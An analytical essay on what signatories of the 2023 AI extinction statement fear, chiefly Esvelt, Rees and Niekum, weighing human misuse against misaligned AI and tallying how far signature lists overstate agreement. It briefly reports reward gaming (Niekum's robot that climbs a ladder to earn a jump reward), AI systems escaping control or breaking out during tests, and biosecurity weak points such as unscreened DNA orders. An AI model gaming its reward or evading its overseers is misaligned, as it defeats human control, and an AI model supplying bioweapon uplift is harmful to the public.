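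He was still making this argument three years later. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, Esvelt (2026) wrote that defenses that work against "blind evolution" will fail against a competent attacker who can see them and design around them. His example was the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of researchers working on biological weapons and continued the program after signing a treaty banning them. In the interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he credited himself with "a bit of a security mindset" and quoted a saying from cybersecurity. He is a biologist, but he reasons about attackers much as Schneier does.

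In Esvelt's worst case, the virus could cause civilization to collapse without killing everyone. Enough essential workers might die, fall ill or refuse to go out without protective equipment that people would lose some combination of food, water, power and law enforcement. He argued that such a virus is possible because a natural one that infects rabbits kills more than 90 percent of the adults. The rabbit virus is evidence that a virus can be both very lethal and contagious in a mammal, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to make one that did the same to humans.

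He spoke of pathogens that could "kill billions and set back civilisation by at least a century." That would be far worse than anything Schneier described, but short of the extinction named in the statement they both signed.

Esvelt answered the many people who doubt that anyone would want such a thing by distinguishing people who want to kill everyone from those who only want to bring down civilization. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, believed technology would eventually make people less than human, and murdered people with mail bombs to fight it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse. It started chemical and biological weapons programs, and a trained virologist led its biological work. The cult produced botulinum toxin and tried to make anthrax, but it never had a virus that could start a pandemic.

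Bengio feared that such people would build a rogue AI, but Esvelt feared they would make a virus, using AI for advice at most.

Esvelt also estimated how many people already had the skills to make one of the simpler viruses from published instructions. He started with about 125 new virology doctorates in the United States each year, multiplied by four to include related fields, and multiplied by three to cover the rest of the world. That gives 1,500 people a year, or 30,000 over a 20-year career. For the most complex viruses, his estimate fell to a couple of hundred people. The 30,000 figure depends heavily on the factor of four, which was a guess, though he left out students and technicians.

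Critics reply that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn only through practice. Esvelt accepted that some of these skills are hard to pick up alone. But he argued that research is hard because most experiments fail, and that someone following a detailed protocol isn't doing research. He described a graduate student who had never worked in virology but completed a design task from published instructions without his help. He admitted that an anecdote isn't data. She was also an MIT student with some relevant training, and designing something on paper is easier than making it work.

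Many people had the skills for such an attack, but Esvelt said nobody had carried one out because no publicly known virus looked really likely to cause a pandemic. People already have immunity to, or vaccines against, the obvious candidates. For that reason he was "actually not all that concerned" about the danger in 2023. He expected this to change, because well-meaning scientists were searching for dangerous viruses in order to prevent natural outbreaks, and they would publish their findings, which might give terrorists much of the knowledge they needed.

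He thought even a small chance of a pandemic justified more precautions. He assumed the virus behind the 1918 influenza had a 5 percent chance of causing a pandemic if someone released it today, and that such a pandemic would kill 20 million people. Each release would cause an expected one million deaths (0.05 × 20 million), which he compared to a nuclear weapon exploding in a major city. Governments spend heavily to prevent nuclear terrorism, and he found it absurd that they didn't even require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

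### What AI adds to Esvelt's threat model

Esvelt told 80,000 Hours he worried that large language models could give more people access to existing pathogens, and that future models might explain how to create worse ones. To explore the question of access, he had asked students without scientific training to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four viruses and outlined ways to obtain them.

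That exercise couldn't show how much the chatbots had added, because no other group tried the same task with only a search engine. *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), a set of slides published on the California State Assembly's website, summarizes two trials that had such comparison groups and found less alarming results, both published in January 2024. OpenAI gave research tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and those with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. RAND, a research institute, had small teams spend up to 80 hours planning a biological attack and also found no significant difference.

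Esvelt didn't think these results settled the matter. The OpenAI trial had not shown that the two groups performed equally well, so GPT-4 might have given some help that the trial was too small to detect. He suspected that misuse was limited by the models' errors and by users who didn't yet know how to get useful information from them. Neither limit is likely to last, since models improve and users gain experience. He also cited the models' strong results in virology troubleshooting.

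He wrote in May 2025 that if progress continued, "substantial uplift is likely within 1-3 years." Uplift is the extra ability someone gains by using AI. His forecast runs until the spring of 2028 and doesn't cover whether anyone will use that ability to kill people.

The slides also describe a case related to his other concern, that AI could lead to worse weapons than nature has produced. A model had designed a toxin that he estimated would be more lethal than any natural one, using a biological fact he didn't know. The case suggests that AI might not only pass on existing knowledge to people who lack training but also give experts ideas they would not have had.

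Esvelt considers society's vulnerability to biological weapons extremely concerning even without AI. In one test he cites, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA from a pandemic virus to a customer who used a false name and had no reason to order it. Better screening of DNA orders would help against any attacker, whether or not they used a chatbot.

He suggested mandatory safety tests and legal liability for AI companies, along with protection for whistleblowers. He also proposed leaving the most dangerous biology papers out of AI training data. He and his colleagues had identified a set that made up about 1 percent of PubMed, a large database of medical research, but nobody had yet tested how well removing it would work.

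These measures are meant to stop people. Neither of the two concerns he listed involves an AI system with goals of its own, and his slides don't mention one, so his record should say "silent" on AI takeover. Some of his remedies would also help against misaligned AI. The virus-designing system in Bengio's climate example would need DNA too, and a supplier that screened orders might refuse to send any.

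Esvelt does not oppose all use of AI in biology. In *AI-generated biological viruses?*, an interview by Bedford and Lopez (2026) for the Boston broadcaster GBH, he warned about misuse but also explained that AI-generated viruses could help treat infections.

It is doubtful that he counts as an outsider. Open Philanthropy, the EA funder that also supported LawZero, recommended $1 million for his research under its program on global catastrophic risks. It later recommended about $2.6 million more for his work on biosecurity, mainly on detecting threats early. It was already supporting that work in March 2021, two years before he signed the extinction statement. On the other hand, he had invented a technology that can spread through wild species by itself, and his slides list it under "personal history/bias." Such an invention would give any biologist reason to worry about misuse, even one with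 no ties to effective altruism.

### Martin Rees and fragile societies

Martin Rees, a Cambridge astrophysicist and Britain's former Astronomer Royal, also signed the extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety. In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), he names an engineered pandemic and the breakdown of the global networks that supply electricity and the internet as his worst nightmares.

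Rees says that other countries can detect someone building a nuclear bomb, but "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen." The obvious way to catch that person would be to watch everyone with the right training, and Rees worries about how to eliminate the risk "without intrusive surveillance." He is also pessimistic about rules. He told Scientific American that "whatever can be done will be done somewhere by someone," and that rules would be as hard to enforce as drug laws.

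In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, an essay for Prospect magazine, Rees points out that English villages in the 14th century kept functioning even when the Black Death killed almost half their people. He thinks that in a pandemic, a modern society could break down as soon as its hospitals overflowed, which might happen while the fatality rate was still a fraction of 1 percent. Medieval villagers produced most of what they needed, while people in a modern city depend on deliveries, electricity and the work of thousands of strangers.

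The same dependence explains Rees's fear about networks. According to the podcast Keen On America's summary of his appearance, he warned that society could collapse within "two or three days" if electricity and the internet failed.

Covid-19 partly tested Rees's argument about hospitals. In 2020 it overwhelmed hospitals in several countries, but shops still had food and the power mostly stayed on, so overflowing hospitals alone are probably not enough to bring down a society. Esvelt's version requires the workers who run essential services to stop working, which would probably take a much deadlier disease. Rees's argument is stronger for the networks, since a city without electricity soon loses its water supply, its communications and most of its food deliveries.

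Rees worries about accidents as well as misuse. He told Scientific American that "bioerror and bioterror" ranked highest on his personal risk register for the next 10 to 20 years. Bioerror is an accident, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. He likewise expects networks to fail through either cyberattacks or malfunctions. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that even one individual could do serious damage by disrupting power grids. His deeper worry is that society has become so fragile that one person could cause a disaster, whether through malice or carelessness.

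The ranking is also ambiguous. A risk register normally ranks items by both likelihood and potential damage, so the first item may be neither the most likely nor the most damaging.

Rees is one of the few signatories on record as doubting AI takeover scenarios. The host of Keen On America quotes him as "very skeptical" of them and contrasts him with Hinton, the previous day's guest. This comes from the host's summary rather than a transcript, so only the two quoted words are certain to be Rees's own.

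In an episode summary published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, a different interviewer asks why Rees considers AI one of the foremost existential risks. This description and the earlier one could both be accurate. AI might help someone design a pathogen, or might run a power grid that fails, without trying to take control. A person who expected that could sincerely sign a sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI." But *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Rees's signature as support for the view that artificial general intelligence is dangerous, without mentioning his doubts.

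Like Esvelt, Rees isn't hostile to new technology. In *The World in 2050 and Beyond* (2017), he argued that people should be "evangelists for new technologies" because the world can't provide enough food and clean energy without them. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), he told the House of Lords that machine learning was potentially a stupendous breakthrough but that AI was still "at the baby stage."

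Rees founded CSER with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who later donated to LawZero. This links him to people who fund AI safety work, but he published *Our Final Century*, a book about the dangers of uncontrolled scientific advance, in 2003, several years before effective altruism took shape as a movement. His concern can't have come from the movement, so he is an outsider, though his record should mention CSER.

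### Scott Niekum and the robot with a ladder

Scott Niekum runs a robotics and machine learning laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He signed the extinction statement and discussed it on NPR the week it came out, in an interview that Michigan Public republished as *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*. The interviewer asked whether unregulated AI would end civilization.

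Niekum answered with an example of misalignment. Suppose someone wants to teach a robot to jump and rewards it for every inch it gets off the ground. The robot might earn the reward by fetching a ladder and climbing it instead of jumping, and it might scratch something along the way. He then asked listeners to imagine a self-driving car or an AI weapon system taking its instructions just as literally.

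Barto had described the same problem. A weapon that follows instructions too literally could kill people, but Niekum didn't explain how such errors would lead to the end of civilization. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, he said nothing in the interview about machines that resist their operators or seek power.

He also talked about harms that had already happened. Facial recognition works less well on Black people and has led to false arrests, and AI has amplified misinformation. He briefly mentioned misuse, saying that a chatbot can write code for hacking. He described all these dangers as "a spectrum" and expected the types and levels of risk to increase as systems became more capable.

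If a "main" fear means the worst one, Niekum's is closer to misalignment than misuse, because he chose misalignment when asked about the end of civilization. The evidence is one short, edited interview that doesn't cover how his concern began, so it is unknown whether he counts as an outsider.

### Whether field predicts fear

Esvelt and Niekum fit the expected pattern almost perfectly, but Rees doesn't fit it at all. Including signatories from earlier interviews and writings makes the pattern less clear.

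| Field | Signatories | Danger they emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Esvelt | People who make pathogens |
| Computer security | Schneier | Human hackers who use AI |
| Computer security | Lie | AI models that break out during tests |
| Astrophysics | Rees | Pathogens and failing networks, through malice or error |
| AI research | Hinton, Bengio, Krueger | AI systems that escape human control |
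| AI research | Niekum | AI systems that take instructions too literally |
| AI research | Barto | Untested products and propaganda |
| AI research | Isola, Rosman | Weapons, including toxic agents |
| Theoretical computer science | Aaronson | People who weaponize AI, then misaligned AI as well |

A scientist's field seems to predict what kind of disaster they fear better than it predicts who or what they think would cause it. Schneier and Lie are both security researchers who worry about computer break-ins, but only Schneier emphasized human hackers.

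AI researchers are the least predictable group. Isola and Rosman talked mainly about what people would do with AI. Barto is an even clearer exception, because misspecified rewards are a standard problem in reinforcement learning, the field he helped create.

The reverse prediction works somewhat better. Most of the signatories here who rank misaligned AI as their top concern are AI researchers, so it would be surprising if a biologist or security expert did the same. The exception is Koppel, who signed the pause letter and trains software engineers.

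Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also counts against a simple link between people's jobs and their fears. It reports that almost all the AI leaders Axios asked in private named a killer pathogen as the AI risk that worried them most. These leaders build AI, yet they chose a biological disaster in which a bad actor uses their models. Axios does not say how many people answered or who they were. Company leaders are also more comfortable fearing what a criminal might do with their product than what the product might do by itself.

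Bill Gates signed the extinction statement, though he is not a scientist. IFLScience's *Bill Gates Warns Really "Bad People" Will Exploit AI* (2026) reports that he expects bad people to use AI to cause "a lot of negative surprises" in the next few years and considers an AI takeover possible later. He made his fortune in software and has spent much of it on global health, so either fear would fit his background.

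A scientist's field might shape what they fear for at least two reasons, one of which is knowledge. Esvelt knows how researchers make viruses and can see that the barriers are lower than most people assume. Hinton knows how a neural network learns and can see that nobody fully controls what it learns. If knowledge is the reason, scientists deserve the most trust on the part of the threat model they have studied. Esvelt's evidence about DNA suppliers should then carry more weight than his forecast about language models, and Hinton's views on whether a system might seek control should carry more weight than his warnings about new viruses.

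The other reason is that people more easily imagine disasters involving things they handle every day, and journalists tend to ask biologists about biology. Neither reason applies to Rees, who is an expert on neither viruses nor machine learning and had been writing about a wide range of threats for two decades before he signed. He still put pathogens and failing networks ahead of AI takeover. Professional habit can't explain that ranking, though his broader view doesn't make it right.

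The sample can't show how strong the link is. Its only biologist, Esvelt, is well known for warning about engineered pathogens, so choosing him partly guarantees the result. Biologists who didn't think AI could lead to a catastrophe would also have been less likely to sign. A fairer test would be to pick signatories at random from each field and ask them all the same question, with "main" defined as soonest, most likely or worst.

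For now, a signatory's job title is a reasonable basis for a first guess about which disaster they have in mind, but it doesn't reliably show whether they fear misuse or misalignment.

| Entry | Esvelt | Rees | Niekum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements signed | The extinction statement | The extinction statement | The extinction statement |
| Soonest danger named | People who use AI to help them make pathogens, with "substantial uplift" likely within one to three years of May 2025 | Engineered pathogens and network failures, without a ranking between them | Biased facial recognition and misinformation, which he said were already causing harm |
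| Likeliest danger named | No ranking | No separate ranking; "bioerror and bioterror" highest overall for the next 10 to 20 years | No ranking |
| Worst outcome named | Billions of deaths and the collapse of civilization | A global catastrophe after an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of networks | Unspecified catastrophe; his example was AI that takes its instructions too literally |
| AI takeover | Silent | Doubted | Silent |
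| Change over time | Not very worried about an immediate attack in 2023; expected AI to increase the danger soon by 2025 | None in his main fears | None that he reports |
| Outsider | Doubtful, because of EA funding | Yes, with a link to Tallinn through CSER | Unknown |

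## How many fit each description, and whether signature lists overstate agreement

The case records cover 16 signatories, 12 of whom signed the extinction statement. The table below labels each danger they named as misuse or misalignment if one clearly fits, and as "mixed or other" if not. "Mixed or other" includes answers that name both dangers, harms that are neither, such as lost jobs, and disasters that could be deliberate or accidental, such as the network failures Rees fears.

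The table uses each person's latest view and counts only what people said in their own names, so it leaves out the joint statements that Yao signed. A blank means the person has not said. In the last column, "unknown" means there is no record of how the person's concern began, and "doubtful" means there is a specific reason for doubt, such as EA funding.

| Signatory | Soonest | Likeliest | Worst | AI takeover | Outsider |
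|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | Misalignment | | Misalignment | Affirmed | Doubtful |
| Vardi | Mixed or other | | | Left open | Unknown |
| Barto | Mixed or other | | | Silent | Yes |
| Isola | | Misuse | | Silent | Unknown |
| Rosman | Mixed or other | | Misuse | Silent | Unknown |
| Koppel | | | Misalignment | Implied | Unknown |
| Marcus | Mixed or other | | Misuse | Doubted for the near term | Unknown |
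| Schneier | Misuse | | Mixed or other | Doubted | Yes |
| Aaronson | Misuse | | Mixed or other | Affirmed since 2025 | Doubtful |
| Hinton | Misuse | | Misalignment | Affirmed | Yes |
| Bengio | Mixed or other | | Misalignment | Affirmed | Probably |
| Yao | | | | Silent | Probably |
| Lie | Mixed or other | | | Silent | Unknown |
| Esvelt | Misuse | | Misuse | Silent | Doubtful |
| Rees | Mixed or other | | Mixed or other | Doubted | Yes |
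| Niekum | Mixed or other | | Misalignment | Silent | Unknown |

The totals depend heavily on which reading of "main danger" we use.

| Group | Reading | Misuse | Misalignment | Mixed or other | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Soonest | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| All 16 | Likeliest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All 16 | Worst | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Without the 3 doubtful outsiders | Soonest | 2 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
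| Without the 3 doubtful outsiders | Likeliest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Without the 3 doubtful outsiders | Worst | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Only the 6 clear or probable outsiders | Soonest | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Only the 6 clear or probable outsiders | Likeliest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the 6 clear or probable outsiders | Worst | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Scientists named misuse over misalignment as the soonest danger by four to one, but named misalignment as the worst by five to three. Hinton is counted once for misuse and once for misalignment. The count by likelihood is nearly useless, because only Isola said which danger he thought most likely. Several others gave a probability for one outcome, such as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for AI taking control, but never compared it with a probability for misuse.

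In the table, only Esvelt names misuse as both the soonest and the worst danger, and only Krueger names misalignment as both. It is doubtful whether either of them counts as an outsider to effective altruism. If they are excluded, nobody left in the table fits either description on more than one reading.

Misalignment's five-to-three lead also depends on how we classified three people. Koppel feared extinction but didn't explain how it would happen. Niekum gave one example, about a robot and a ladder. Bengio's worst case includes someone who releases a dangerous AI on purpose. Moving these three to "mixed or other" would leave two people under misalignment and three under misuse. The count by soonest danger is a little less sensitive to such choices. If we used Bengio's 2023 testimony instead of his later remarks about AI agents, misuse would lead by five to one.

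### From a dozen signatories to 690

The list on the Center for AI Safety's website had about 690 names by October 2024, and the center labels about 310 of them "AI Scientists." Nine of the twelve people in the table who signed the extinction statement named a worst danger, and two of those nine, Rosman and Esvelt, named misuse.

Suppose *N* people signed a statement, *n* of them have explained themselves, and *m* of those *n* are misuse-centered. The misuse-centered share of the whole list is then between *m*/*N*, if none of the silent signatories are misuse-centered, and (*m* + *N* − *n*)/*N*, if all of them are.

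For misuse, with *N* = 690, *n* = 9 and *m* = 2, the lower limit is 2/690, or 0.3 percent, and the upper limit is (2 + 690 − 9)/690 = 683/690, or 99 percent. For misalignment, where *m* is 4, the range is 0.6 to 99.3 percent. The records are therefore consistent with almost everyone on the list fearing misuse most, or almost nobody.

The width of the range is the share of signatories who haven't explained themselves, which is 681 out of 690. What the other nine said hardly affects the range. If researchers classified another 100 signatories, it would still be 84 percentage points wide. They would have to classify 552 in total to narrow it to 20 points.

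A narrower estimate requires an assumption about the silent signatories. If they resemble the nine who have spoken, about 22 percent of the list is misuse-centered and 44 percent misalignment-centered. But even a random sample of nine would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 79 percent for the misalignment-centered share, and these nine were not chosen at random. They are in the table because they wrote essays, testified or gave interviews, and people who do that may well have stronger or more unusual views than other signatories.

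A random sample of 100 signatories would give a much better estimate, within roughly 10 points either way, if all of them answered, but they probably wouldn't. Struckman and Kupiec heard from 37 of the 143 people they emailed. Even if all 37 had stated a clear ranking, the possible share of the 143 who held a given ranking would have spanned 74 points, because any number of the other 106 might have held it.

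### Surveys of other experts

Surveys of AI researchers in general are an imperfect way to fill the gap. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that of 3,718 answers about researchers' greatest worry, 10.6 percent concerned malicious use, 4.0 percent alignment and control, and 3.4 percent existential risk. They emphasize the last figure, calling it a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term risks.

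However, comparing malicious use with existential risk alone exaggerates the gap, because someone who worries about misaligned AI could appear under either of the two smaller headings. Together these cover at most 7.4 percent of answers, since some answers may fall under both. Malicious use is still more common, but by about three to two rather than three to one.

Another 9.9 percent of answers came under "misuse," which the researchers defined as incorrect or inappropriate use. Their example calls AI a powerful tool that people can misuse "in the wrong hands," which sounds deliberate. If all these answers were about people who intend harm, the share for deliberate harm could be as high as 20.5 percent. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the answers, writes for Responsible AI UK that few respondents described specific uses, which left their meaning ambiguous. The signature lists have the same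 ambiguity, which remained here even with a written answer from each person.

The survey dates from June and July 2024, and about 5 percent of the 99,516 people invited completed it. It covered AI researchers of every opinion, whereas signatories chose to sign a warning. Probably more than 3.4 percent of the people who signed a sentence about extinction were most worried about that risk.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may revise their answers in later rounds. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared most often among the experts' top three concerns, at 26.8 percent. But when the experts rated how severe the harm would be over five years, "dangerous capabilities" tied for first with competition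 between developers.

Dangerous capabilities include skill at deception, hacking and designing weapons. The experts gave them a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low bar. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Because dangerous capabilities, one of the two risks ranked most severe, covers both misuse and misalignment, we can't tell from the ranking which of those the experts thought worse.

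At least six names on the extinction statement, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, are also listed in the study as authors or acknowledged participants. So some signatories have probably given researchers the kind of ranking missing from the table. But the study reports its answers anonymously and in aggregate, so nobody can match them to the signatures.

### How people have used the lists

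On the day the extinction statement appeared, Dan Hendrycks told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He said it was a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that there were only "a handful of doomers."

The first remark seems fair as a description of industry leaders. The chief executives of three large AI companies had signed a statement that used the word "extinction," and Hendrycks knew things about their private views that outsiders didn't. The second remark goes further. A "doomer" usually means someone who expects AI itself to destroy humanity, and readers could easily conclude that every signer was one. But Schneier signed, and two days later he wrote that he didn't think AI posed a risk of extinction at all.

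The organizers interpreted the sentence more narrowly than its wording required. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety attributed the danger of extinction to "advanced, future AI systems." The following week, its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* repeated that phrase and listed cyberattacks and weaponization among other risks, separately from extinction. A biologist who signed because terrorists might use AI to make a virus would have found her fear among those other risks, although the sentence she signed covers it.

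The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the year, reports that Britain's prime minister responded directly to the statement and that the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her annual address. The center also credits the statement with moving AI extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window," the range of ideas people can discuss publicly without seeming extreme. To have that effect, the statement had to make the subject respectable, and a long list of eminent names could do that even if the signatories disagreed about how AI might cause extinction.

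News stories then attached the signatures to particular scenarios. A photo caption in The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* mentions that Anthropic's chief executive signed the 2023 statement. The caption is accurate, but the story is about a superhuman AI that wipes out humanity, so a reader would naturally assume that the statement described that scenario. Some forum posts also list signatures as support for the claim that artificial general intelligence is dangerous, as one did with Rees's.

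The vagueness that allows such readings also helped the statement attract signatures. A commenter on the forum post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* called saying little "essential" to getting so many impressive names, because each additional claim gives someone a reason not to sign. Hendrycks had told reporters much the same. The list is therefore broad partly because the statement commits its signatories to so little, and anyone who cites the list in support of a more specific claim can't assume that the same people would have signed that claim.

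### What the critics had to go on

The philosopher Seth Lazar, with Howard and Narayanan, published one of the first replies, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the day of the statement. They conceded that "risks from AI" was ambiguous but thought it implied "an autonomous rogue agent." They argued that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely to do much earlier, and they thought most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet."

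They inferred that last claim from what the signatories did, not from a survey. They argued that if the company leaders who signed really expected their current or next systems to kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centers, but they hadn't. This argument is reasonable for executives but poor for a physicist or biologist with no data center to close. An executive might also think that stopping alone would only let a competitor build such systems first.

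The available records are mixed. Schneier said that he agreed with Lazar and his colleagues, but Hinton had said that same month that AI smarter than people might be only five years away. Even if most signatories thought runaway AI was distant, they might still have considered it the worst danger.

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, knew many of the statement's signatories and thought they meant well, but he objected in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk,”* that they had given "no tangible scenario" for how extinction would happen. He went through the eight kinds of risk on the Center for AI Safety's website and concluded that only weaponization had a clear path to extinction. He noted that even there, the center's main example was chemical weapons, which are already banned.

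Cristianini's evidence was the center's website and the two public statements. He was right about the statement, but not about everyone who signed it. Earlier in May, Bengio had published an essay describing five routes to a rogue AI, and Hinton had explained on television why an AI system might seek control. Aaronson found those scenarios partly unconvincing, but they were specific enough to argue with. Cristianini's objection applies much better to the hundreds of signatories who have never described a scenario.

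Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that some signatories imagined an AI that becomes conscious and deliberately wipes out humanity. He said others imagined that people would hand over infrastructure, defense and markets to AI, and that a series of unlikely events would then destroy civilization. He attributed both scenarios to "prior public remarks" but didn't name anyone who had made them or say how many people had.

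Neither of Calo's scenarios fits the records well. Consciousness plays no part in Hinton's argument, and he declined to discuss it for that reason. The second scenario resembles some of Krueger's fears and some of the risks described in the Science paper. Calo dismissed the signatories' fears, but both of his scenarios leave out people who use AI to cause harm on purpose, which was Esvelt's main concern and a large part of Aaronson's.

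Calo also suspected that market forces were at work, because warnings about a distant apocalypse cost companies less than fixing biased products and make their technology sound powerful. Dylan Baker, a research engineer, called the statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Commercial interest could explain why some executives signed, but it is a weaker explanation for retired professors like Barto and Hinton. Calo believed that most signatories were sincere.

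Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, asked instead how many researchers had not signed, in his letter *Existential Risk?*. He cited Chris Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, who said a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share the fear of extinction. Ng had no figures either. Manning's claim was also about the whole field, so it could be true even if every signatory feared AI takeover.

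None of these critics offered data about what the signatories believed. Neither did Hendrycks when he said that many people privately shared such concerns. Struckman and Kupiec did ask signatories, but about a different text, the pause letter, and they steered people toward immediate concerns.

### The case against the charge

People who rank misuse first do not necessarily dismiss misalignment. Of the four people in the table who named misuse as the soonest danger, Hinton and Aaronson treat AI takeover as a real possibility. Across all 16 records, four people affirm that possibility, one implies it, three doubt it, one left the question open, and seven said nothing about it, so nobody ruled it out. Saying either that the signatories take AI takeover seriously or that they mostly reject it therefore overstates what is known.

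Ranking the two fears can also hide connections between them. Simon Friederich, a philosopher of science at the University of Groningen, signed the extinction statement. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), he has argued that an artificial general intelligence aligned with human goals would create severe risks of misuse, probably with catastrophic results, because some people would want it to do terrible things. *Misalignment or misuse?* also argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, so reducing one risk could increase the other. Friederich can agree that misaligned AI is dangerous and still object when someone uses his signature to argue that alignment research is the solution.

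Later texts are more specific, which answers part of the criticism. The superintelligence statement makes control a condition for going ahead, the International Dialogues list loss of control, and the containment letter calls for better alignment. Anyone who wants to show that scientists outside effective altruism worry about control can cite these and rely less on the 2023 sentence. But because the later texts were more explicit and had different signatories, it would be a mistake to assume that the 2023 signatories meant the same thing.

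Disagreement about the main danger is also common among AI safety specialists, so it is a poor test of whether outsiders take the subject seriously. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organization FAR AI published in 2024, an interviewer asked 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how. The most common answer was takeover by a misaligned system. Seven people accepted that scenario to some degree, two explicitly disagreed with it, and one was more worried about people misusing models that anyone can download.

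The interviewer warns that "seven held this view" doesn't mean the other ten disagreed, because not every interview covered every topic. The formula for the signatories also applies here. If all eight who took neither side accepted the takeover story, the share would be 15 out of 17, or 88 percent. If none did, it would be 7 out of 17, or 41 percent. So most of these specialists may not have accepted the takeover story, the scenario their field is best known for.

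The signatories would recognize their reasons for disagreeing. Alex Turner thought AI might take over, but only because a person had told it to, a scenario close to the deliberate release that Bengio feared. Nora Belrose estimated about a 1 percent chance of an AI takeover and about a 5 percent chance of a permanent concentration of wealth and power. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur.

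At least six of the 17 had signed the extinction statement, among them Krueger and Gillian Hadfield, who later signed the containment letter too. Hadfield feared that AI systems would spread through banking and law without being able to follow the rules people live by. People would stop trusting those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy might never recover. Her scenario is closer to misalignment than to misuse, and it requires neither a criminal nor a machine that seeks power. Few people who read "extinction from AI" would have thought of it.

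The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would exaggerate the disagreement. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, and its staff would almost certainly have added to the seven. But everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI fairly seriously, and they still described it differently.

Other specialists show signs of the same split. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers about five scenarios and found "considerable disagreement" about which were most likely. It listed misuse separately from war, so people who feared deliberate harm had to divide their answers between two options. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a reader complained that widely read memos had promoted the danger of people using AI to seize power. An organizer agreed that some talks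 and some of the most popular memos had emphasized this danger, but doubted that they had influenced attendees much. The reader also described the attendees as selected for views close to effective altruism. If that is right, concern about misuse does not show that a signatory comes from outside effective altruism.

### What a signature supports

Whether citing the lists overstates agreement depends on the claim being supported. The table starts with the claims that signatures support best.

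| Claim | Support from signatures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI could be catastrophic | Strong | Nobody in the records who signed the extinction statement denied it, and Schneier still believed it after regretting his signature |
| Reducing the danger should be a global priority | Strong | The extinction statement asks for this |
| AI systems can do serious harm that nobody ordered | Strong for the containment letter, weak for the extinction statement | Only the containment letter describes such harm |
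| AI could cause human extinction | Moderate | The extinction statement uses the word, but Schneier signed without believing it |
| People could lose control of advanced AI | Moderate for the superintelligence statement, weak for the extinction statement | The superintelligence statement requires control but doesn't say what would happen without it |
| Misaligned AI is the main danger | None | None of these statements ranks the dangers |
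| Misuse is the main danger | None | None of these statements ranks the dangers |

"Hundreds of experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction" is a fair summary of the 2023 list, with at least one known exception. Critics are right that "Hundreds of experts fear that AI will turn against us" overstates agreement, because the signatories were never asked about that cause. But critics make the same mistake when they claim that most signatories are really worried about people misusing AI, since both claims attribute a view to the same 681 silent signatories.

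People who want to show that scientists fear misaligned AI could avoid most of the overstatement by citing individuals instead of lists. Hinton and Bengio have explained at length why they think AI might escape human control, and readers can judge their arguments. A signature comes with no argument, and Schneier's wrongly suggested that he feared misaligned AI.
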